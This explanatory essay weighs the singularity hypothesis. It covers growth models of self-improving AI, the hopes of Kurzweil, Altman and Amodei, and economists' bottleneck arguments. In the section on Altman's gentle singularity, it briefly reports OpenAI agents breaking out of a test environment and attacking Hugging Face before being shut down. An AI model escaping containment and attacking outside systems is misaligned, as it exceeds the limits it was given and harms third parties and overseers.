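Solomonoff's calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), allowed the work to change. As Thorstad sets it out, Bostrom's equation is

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period. Optimization power will tend to rise by itself once AI contributes to the design effort, so most of the argument is about recalcitrance.

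In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a case in which people and the AI contribute equally at first, the AI's contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence, and further improvement gets easier in the same proportion. The last assumption is very generous. The table keeps the starting speed and the effort at each level of intelligence the same, and varies only how the difficulty of improvement changes.

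| As intelligence rises, difficulty | Intelligence doubles after | Intelligence rises a thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The times for the first doubling differ by a factor of about two. Someone who saw only that doubling and measured it imprecisely could easily mistake one case for another.

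Bostrom had concrete reasons to expect low difficulty. If the first human-level AI were a simulated brain, its makers could quickly simplify the simulation so that it ran faster, or simulate other people's brains as well. If a system had learned from a small database, its makers could give it the whole Library of Congress. They could also run it on more and better hardware. All of these could improve a system, some of them probably quickly. But each could run out, as Bostrom conceded for simulated brains, and the thousandfold column depends on difficulty staying low through many rounds of improvement.

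### The threshold for explosive growth

Bostrom's ratio leaves open how quickly effort and difficulty change. The research equation from growth economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, has an exponent for each: λ for effort and β for difficulty. When the research labour is all AI, and so equals computing power C times efficiency A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

One doubling of A, with C fixed, shows what the exponent means. The same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Some of that work is duplicated, so useful effort rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is less than two if λ is below 1. But ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^β times as much useful effort as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and growth is explosive, and if β is larger,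 they get longer.

Solomonoff's example has λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each doubling instead needs 50 per cent more work than the last, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each doubling needs twice as much work, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Solomonoff's conclusion therefore still holds when difficulty rises, as long as each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last.

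*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expresses the threshold in terms of returns on investment. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested, the inputs grow by 1 per cent per period. If doubling the inputs to 400 doubles the output to 40, growth stays at 1 per cent. If it quadruples the output to 80, growth rises to 2 per cent, and the inputs double again sooner. For research, growth accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research input doubles, which means that λ divided by β is above 1.

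A small difference on either side of the threshold has large effects in the long run. Let A start at 1 with a growth rate of 1 a year, and take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The exponent is 1.1, and the solution is

A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)¹⁰

which is infinite after ten years. The first doubling takes 8.0 months, and each later one takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. Now swap the values, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6. The exponent is 0.9, and the solution is

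A = (1 + 0.1t)¹⁰

which is finite at every date. The first doubling takes 8.6 months, and each later one takes about 7 per cent more time. Published estimates of λ/β vary far more widely than these two cases, so nobody can yet tell which side of the threshold AI research is on.

Growth in the slower case is still very fast. Its rate falls by half over ten years, but by then A has reached 1,024, and after thirty years it is above a million. Proving that β slightly exceeds λ would therefore rule out a mathematical singularity in this model, but not a thousandfold rise in a decade. If growth began at 0.1 a year instead of 1, both cases would unfold ten times more slowly, and the explosive case would take a century to reach infinity.

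### More labour or more intelligence

The research equation does not quite establish Good's conclusion. A measures efficiency, so if A rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run a hundred times as many researchers, or the same number a hundred times as fast, but none of the researchers becomes more intelligent. Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. By his definitions, human-level AI could drive A to infinity without ever producing AI+.

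This makes the modern argument easier to defend than Good's in one respect, because it needs only machines that match human researchers, not an ultraintelligent machine or a scale of intelligence. Ord expects that a workforce of such machines would also look for ways to raise intelligence. That is a reasonable guess, but the equation does not describe how difficult it would be to raise intelligence.

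Some problems may remain unsolved however much efficient labour is applied to them. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed on tasks without such a check. If he is right, a firm could have an enormous AI workforce that is excellent at writing code but no better than people at judging which research questions are worth asking.

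The equation also has no ceiling. With constant λ and β, diminishing returns can slow the growth of A but can never stop it, which Ord regards as a by-product of the simple formula. Subtracting a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels the growth adds a ceiling and bends the curve into an S. For exponential growth, the result is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

and A levels off at K. When A is a hundredth of K, it grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling at all. Measurements taken that early would reveal almost nothing about whether the explosion would end at a hundred times the current level or at a billion.

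## What believers in the technology industry hope for

Many people who build technology want to see the result of self-improving AI, though a person could accept the equations for it without wanting that. Their hopes fall into three kinds. Some want to escape death themselves. Some want everyone to be healthy and rich, with no need to do work they dislike. Others want intelligence to spread beyond the Earth, whether or not they are there to see it.

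Enthusiasts for the singularity often both hope for it and expect it, so it takes some care to tell which of their statements are predictions. People hope for an outcome if they want it and think it possible, but they expect it if they think it likely, even if they don't want it.

### Survival, abundance and purpose

The hope of personal survival is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Kurzweil expects this to happen in stages. Better medicine would keep people alive until engineers can build microscopic robots, and Mediafax's *Prima persoană care va trăi 1.000 de ani s-a născut deja* reports that he imagines several hundred billion of them in each body, repairing damaged cells. Similar robots would enter the brain without surgery and connect it to computers elsewhere. He expects people and AI to merge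 completely by 2045, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientista prevê que humanos poderão parar de envelhecer a partir de 2032*. Mind uploading, a proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer, would go further because the copy would need no body.

Kurzweil thinks merging with machines would not make us less human. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argues that people have already put language and purpose into machines, and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". He advises Subsense, a company working to connect brains to computers, so he has a professional interest in the idea. In the same feature, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance their brains too far may end their own lives without knowing it.

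A less exotic hope is for shared abundance, including cures for disease, goods that cost almost nothing, and freedom from toil. This does not require people to become machines, and cheap AI could provide much of it even without an intelligence explosion.

People who hope for a larger purpose think humanity could start something greater than itself. Kurzweil expresses this hope in his 2005 book. He divides history into six epochs, and in the last one intelligence spreads from the Earth until the matter and energy of the universe take part in thinking.

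One of these hopes can come true while the others fail. Kurzweil is 78 and would be 97 in 2045, so his hope of survival has a deadline, whereas someone who wants cheap medicine for future generations can wait. If machines filled the galaxy with thought after the last person had died, the hope for a larger purpose might be fulfilled even though nobody had been saved or made rich.

### From the Extropians to the accelerationists

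In the late 1980s and the 1990s, most of these ideas circulated among the Extropians, a small group that formed in California around the philosopher Max More. They took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* describes a community that earnestly discussed AI, mind uploading and civilization on many planets when these were still radical ideas. In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring the singularity about safely.

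Yudkowsky set out the singularitarians' creed in 2000, when he was about twenty. Religion News Service quotes him as saying they believed that the "singularity is a good thing, and that we should help make it happen". He insisted that the event was secular, not mystical. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

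Kurzweil has a more personal hope, that AI can recreate his father, Fredric, a conductor and composer who died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He kept his father's letters, music and other papers, which he hopes AI can use for this. He and his daughter Amy have already made a chatbot that answers questions with passages from Fredric's own writing. The chatbot is modest, but the hope behind it goes beyond keeping living people alive. It assumes that enough records, together with other people's memories, could bring back something close to a person whose brain was never scanned.

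Kurzweil also helped bring the idea to people who had no interest in living forever. In 2009 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. By 2016, according to Playboy's interview *Ray Kurzweil*, it was concentrating on how science could solve water scarcity, overpopulation and energy shortages. Executives could support those aims without expecting anyone ever to upload a mind.

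Guillaume Verdon and other supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, campaigned for fast, unregulated AI development, and the movement gained ground in 2023. They were reacting to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. On an early e/acc website, supporters declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" and promised to speed up AI "to preserve the light of technocapital", which seems to mean a process of technological and economic growth that they valued for its own sake. On that wording, their hope could be fulfilled even if machines replaced humans.

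Not everyone who wants AI to advance quickly necessarily holds this view. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a prominent ally of the accelerationists, but Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world only about as much as the internet did. If Brennan is right, Andreessen wants faster AI without expecting a singularity.

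### Altman's gentle singularity

The people who now run AI companies talk mostly about abundance. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He argued that human progress had long been limited by a lack of intelligence and energy, but that both would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With these and good governance, he wrote, people could in theory have anything else.

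He described three feedback loops that would produce this wealth. In the first, researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. In the second, the money that AI earns pays for more data centres. In the third, people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots might run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots and chips. As machines took over building data centres, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity.

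Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover nearly 20,000 queries. But a system that works on a problem for hours uses far more electricity than one that answers a question, and the price of electricity would depend on how many people wanted to run such systems.

He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought society would grow rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. He also expected people to find new things to do. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us.

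Altman's singularity has little in common with Vinge's, which was a point beyond which the future could not be predicted. Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thought the change would be gradual, with each wonder soon becoming routine. His claim is hard to test because it would fit either a calm decade or a strange one.

By July 2026 Sam Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI firm, had posted on X in January that we had entered the singularity and that 2026 was its year, according to the commentary website Fair Observer. He repeated the claim in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts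 AI models. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the episode did not prove this, because the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's test is stricter than Altman's, and neither Altman nor Musk offered a test that could show his own claim to be false.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was far more specific. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what the world might look like 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI" if everything went right. By this he meant something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. He rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because running experiments and building factories take time.

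Amodei's main prediction was that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results he imagined: the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei also thought that researchers with such AI could cure or prevent most mental illness in the same period.

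He argued that biology could move this fast because about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, arguably drives more than half of its progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. A large supply of talented researchers might therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubted that the speedup could reach a hundredfold, because cells take time to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

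The point about repeat discoverers is weaker than it looks, since early success also brings money, staff and a better laboratory. The delay over CRISPR is better evidence for his view. He also argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the benefit was large and obvious.

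He hoped that poor countries would at least overtake the present living standards of rich ones. He put output per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His dream scenario was growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, about twice China's rate in its fastest decades. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach about $12,400 per person after ten years and the current American level after twenty. To reach the American level in ten years, it would have to grow by about 44 per cent a year.

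Amodei said how confident he was in his predictions, and his confidence varied a great deal. He predicted the medical progress, provided that powerful AI arrived. He was "hopeful, though not confident" about growth in poor countries. He wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was not guaranteed and perhaps not even likely, and that people would have to fight for it. He thought mind uploading was almost certainly possible in principle but probably not achievable within the 5 to 10 years his predictions covered.

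Listeners lose these qualifications. In a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for safer technology, the host Tristan Harris plays clips of AI leaders talking about cancer and other diseases. Amodei says that AI will help us cure cancer, Altman says that his company is building tools that one day can help, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that "maybe we can cure all disease". Harris then sums up the claim as "not help with cancer, not improve treatment, but cure cancer". He has a point about the impression such talk leaves, but his summary omits Amodei's and Altman's "help" and Hassabis's "maybe".

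### How the same forecast produces dread

Yudkowsky had been enthusiastic about benevolent superintelligence, but within about eight months of founding his institute, he began to worry that a machine could be extremely intelligent without being benevolent. If so, the speed he had hoped for was a danger, because people would have less time to find and correct a mistake. He shifted his focus from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a friendly one. He now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and he wants laws to stop it from being built.

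Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that superintelligence was possible and would transform everything, and he still thinks so. But he gave up the sixth claim in the chain, that the result would be good for us. Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". He still seems to want people to escape death, but he no longer expects superintelligence, as companies are now trying to build it, to bring that about.

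The philosopher Émile Torres, who also once embraced transhumanism, rejects the wish itself. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species sidelined and eventually eliminated. Better engineering would not answer this objection, though it might in principle answer Yudkowsky's fear of machines that nobody knows how to make safe. Brennan replies that a copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences might still be Brennan, in which case the change would not amount to extinction.

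Many of these believers are also afraid. Altman listed two tasks for humanity, first to make AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, then to make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. He ended his essay: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that things will clearly not turn out fine by default. Amodei wrote in 2024 that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated his warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power in a second essay in January 2026, sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines.

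### A year of life for every year lived

Most of these hopes have no date that would let anyone check them soon, but Kurzweil's promise about ageing does. He predicts that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) gives Kurzweil's date as about 2032. According to Sözcü's *İnsanlar artık yaşlanmayacak*, from 2029 medicine will give back more than a year for each year lived, for example 14 months.

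People might live for an extraordinarily long time, but Kurzweil does not promise immortality. They would still die in accidents or from diseases that medicine could not yet treat. In rich countries, about one in a thousand people in their early thirties dies each year, and in many of these countries the rate is lower. If the risk stayed at one in a thousand permanently, people would live another thousand years on average.

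United Nations estimates and national statistics show how fast lives have been getting longer.

| Life expectancy in years | 2000 | 2024 | Gain per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, at birth | about 66 | about 73 | over 3 months |
| Japanese women, at birth | 84.6 | 87.1 | about 1 month |
| United States, at birth | 76.8 | 79.0 | about 1 month |
| United States, years remaining at age 65 | 17.6 | 19.7 | about 1 month |

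The bottom row is the closest to what Kurzweil promises, because he is talking about people who are already growing old. Their life expectancy has been rising by about a month a year, and his promise requires it to rise by twelve. The world average has risen faster mainly because fewer children die in poor countries and HIV treatment has spread, neither of which slows ageing.

For the yearly gain to grow from one month to twelve by 2032, it would have to double about every 20 months, starting now. It would be about three and a half months in 2029, and a rise of that size should be visible in official statistics if it continued. A single good year would prove little. American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years between 2021 and 2022, faster than escape velocity requires, but only because deaths from COVID were falling. By 2024 it was 0.2 years above its 2019 level.

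These figures cannot rule out a sudden breakthrough. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a single year, so a drug taken in 2032 that prevented deaths in 2060 would barely raise it at first. For the same reason, nobody could confirm in 2032 that Kurzweil had been right. Amodei similarly argues that treatments for ageing take decades to show their full effect, so researchers would need a faster way to test them.

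Such treatments would also have to be nearly ready by now, but Gefen finds that most of the research is still in cells, animals or preliminary human trials. Much of it targets particular diseases of old age, and curing one of them would lengthen lives less than people tend to expect. Demographers estimate that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

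Amodei's figure is bolder than Kurzweil's. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as saying that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 in a compressed twenty-first century would be "on trend". This assumes that the trend is one of doubling, whereas another gain of 35 years would give 110. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Rich countries have already prevented nearly all of those, so another gain of that size would have to come from slowing ageing.

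Kurzweil's illustration of how the process might work, as reported by Mediafax, uses dates much later than 2032. If nanotechnology solves the problems of 100-year-olds in 2050, they will live to 150, and by 2100 science will have solved the problems that appear at that age. That would be a gain of one year of life per year, but it would begin in 2050, when Kurzweil would be 102.

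## Why many economists doubt it

AI could become far better than people at research while most of the economy kept growing at its usual pace. Economists therefore ask whether very capable AI would make total output grow explosively, which usually means about ten times as fast as today. For the world economy, that would be roughly 30 per cent a year, enough to double output in under three years. Many economists doubt this will happen soon, because an economy needs many different things at once and AI makes only some of them plentiful.

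### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, framed the question so that data could answer it. He noted that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 per cent a year since 1940. We can infer little about the whole economy from this, because people also need food, energy and each other's work. The effect on the economy depends on how easily information can replace these.

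Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of computing relative to labour when computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. As computing gets cheaper, its share of costs grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the second case, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth.

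Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and machines whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because the fast-improving machines make up more and more of the economy and help to produce more machines. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of machines.

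An economy on that path should show certain signs, and Nordhaus looked for them in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, only 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, about 100 years to go |
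| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly after 1960 | Failed |
| Information technology's share of capital rising | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Passed, over 100 years to go |
| Hidden gains showing up in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration | Failed |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital takes about 80 per cent of income, which on the recent trend would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending had shifted slightly the other way, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year. In the 2021 journal version, he kept his conclusion that the singularity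 is not near.

The hundred-year figures deserve less trust than the failed productivity test. They come from extending slow trends in a straight line, but in his own simulation the economy looks fairly ordinary for decades before it takes off. One participant in the online discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* complained that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model.

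A deeper problem is that all the data come from a time when machines could not do most of what people do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that capital is not yet an easy substitute for labour, and they define transformative AI as AI that would make it one. Nordhaus's tests can show that this hadn't happened by 2015, but they can't rule out that it will happen later.

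### What newer data show

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, such as electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. It drops the ratio of capital to output because a fully automated economy should get more and more output from each machine, so the ratio might fall. If so, Nordhaus's finding that this test failed was never evidence against a singularity.

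On 1 July 2026 the group rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence". The neutral ones include output growth and both measures of productivity. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of business capital that consists of software and research. Both are weaker evidence than the rating suggests, because the group compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an old trend can get a strong rating just by continuing, as both of these have. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also repeats a caution from the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs.

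The productivity figures have caused the most argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes a passage from Kurzweil's 2024 book in which even he admitted that he would have expected information technology to raise productivity growth much more than it has. But in February 2026, Fortune reported, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford group, saw a productivity revival in the 2025 data and took it as a sign of AI's power.

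CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests that US productivity growth may have risen because firms shed surplus hours they had carried out of the last downturn. Compared with 2013–2019, the growth of labour input had slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year, while output grew at nearly its old pace. New technology could also cause that, but the growth of capital slowed too, which is odd if machines were replacing people.

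AI may also have been used too little for its effects to show up. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that 5.7 per cent of American work hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve (2026) described an economy reorganizing around AI, with the real effects still concentrated in certain areas.

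### How one slow input holds back the rest

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained why overall growth might stay ordinary even if machines became remarkably capable. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, so concerts grow expensive compared with goods that factories make ever more cheaply. As those cheap goods take up a smaller share of people's spending, further progress in making them adds less to growth, which eventually depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

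Two inputs are enough to show this. Let X be the work that AI does and Z the work that only people can do, with equal weights:

output = 1/(0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

This equation has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the inputs are poor substitutes for each other. Z stays at 1 while X grows. The last two columns show what would happen if the elasticity were 2. The shares assume that each input earns what it adds to output.

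| X | Output, elasticity 0.5 | X's share of income | Output, elasticity 2 | X's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| infinite | 2 | 0% | infinite | 100% |

When substitution is poor, a tenfold rise in AI work increases output by about 80 per cent, and an infinite amount only doubles it. Raising human work, Z, from 1 to 2 would then double output again. Because human work is then the scarce input, it is the only one worth improving, and it earns almost all the income.

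The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, cites estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the economy as a whole. With equal weights, infinite X would multiply output by 1.8 at the lowest estimate and by about 100 at the highest. Even a millionfold increase in X would leave output well short of the higher ceiling, multiplying it by only about 46. These estimates are for capital and labour in general, not AI and people, so they are a poor guide to which ceiling would apply.

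### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones has since made this the centre of his work on AI. He calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain with one weak link fails however strong the others are. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, as Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

His most striking example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of something that accounts for 2 per cent of output raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. This is a good argument against the idea that unlimited code would by itself make us rich. It is less convincing about AI in general, because a program that runs a laboratory or drives a truck does work that statisticians now count as something other than software.

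Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied several important sectors of the American economy and found that the productivity of machines on individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for about half of past growth. The figures are preliminary. The February draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) put the gap between machines and workers at 5 points or more.

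Jones and Tonetti then used the model to project future growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in their projections is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. But they also ran a much faster scenario, in which something like Moore's law applies to everything. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in that scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, faster than China's average in its fastest decades. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. So even with weak links, the growth rate depends heavily on how soon machines take over the tasks people still do.

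Other estimates fall in between. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920.

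Weak links could also make the gains from AI arrive later than the harms. Jones notes that growth won't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are automated, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

An explosion of research might produce little if each new idea takes more research than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

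Computer chips are a well-known example of research becoming less productive. The density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, the productivity of research halved about every 13 years. Growth continued because firms and governments kept hiring more researchers.

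The 18-fold rise is weaker evidence against self-improving AI than it sounds, because it spans more than twenty doublings. If the rise was even, each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research effort than the last. Economy-wide productivity takes about forty years to double, and in that time research productivity halves about three times, so each doubling needs eight or nine times as much effort as the one before. Fully automated research speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the last. Chips easily meet this condition, but the economy as a whole is far from meeting it. Future doublings for chips may be harder than past figures suggest, though, because transistors are getting close to the size of a few atoms.

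### Acemoglu's estimate

The most quoted low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel-winning economist. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. The method is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. AI can help with about 20 per cent of the work in the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all work.
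3. AI cuts the cost of that work by about 15 per cent, counting both labour and other costs.
4. The gain is 4.6 per cent multiplied by 15 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent.

He then lowered the figure to a little over half a per cent, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are fairly easy to learn.

Each input can be disputed. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings come from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published numbers in the same formula and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, ten times as much. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science, which Acemoglu considered possible but unlikely to matter much within ten years.

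His estimate is most useful as a warning against reading too much into a clever chatbot. It has almost no bearing on the singularity hypothesis, because he assumes that AI changes a small part of the economy by a modest amount and does not improve itself.

### Two feedback loops instead of one

In April 2026, four economists who take an explosion seriously replied with a model that includes the diminishing returns Bloom and his co-authors measured. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI systems improve software and chips, which makes more AI labour available for research. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra income pays for more chips and research. Either loop alone might be too weak to overcome diminishing returns, but together they might be strong enough.

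In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that AI taking over only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that AI does a share f of the work in every sector and that the amount of AI labour doubles. If f is 10 per cent, total effort in each sector rises by a tenth of a doubling. The results then feed back into the supply of AI labour:

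- In chip research, Bloom's figures imply that one doubling of effort buys about five doublings of performance, which gives 5f.
- In software research, if one doubling of effort buys one doubling of efficiency, the result is f.
- In ordinary production, labour earns about 60 per cent of income, so output rises by 0.6f and pays for that many more chips.
- Technology in the rest of the economy improves too, but slowly, and adds about 0.3f.

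One doubling of AI labour therefore leads to about 7f further doublings, where f is the share of the work that AI does. The process sustains itself once 7f is greater than 1, which happens when AI does about 14 per cent of the work. Most of the 7 comes from chips. If chip research became as hard as software research is in this example, the threshold would rise to about a third of all work.

In the four economists' boldest result, a simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. By the same rough calculation, fully automated software research contributes one doubling, which is exactly the threshold, and the 5 per cent automation elsewhere adds 0.3, which takes the total past it. Published estimates for software research lie on both sides of one, so this result could fail even without bottlenecks. An economy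 only just past the threshold might also take many decades to explode.

Land, energy and minerals could also limit growth, and Trammell and Korinek consider how much. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today. If they kept a 5 per cent share and machines did everything else, growth would settle at more than ten times its present rate rather than accelerate without end. But if resources turned out to be a weak link, their share would rise towards 100 per cent and growth would eventually stall.

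Anton Korinek, one of the column's authors, now works for Anthropic's research institute, although he did this work at the University of Virginia. In July 2026, he and his co-authors were among more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, who called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI. Signing that statement does not commit anyone to expecting a singularity.

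### When the result survives bottlenecks

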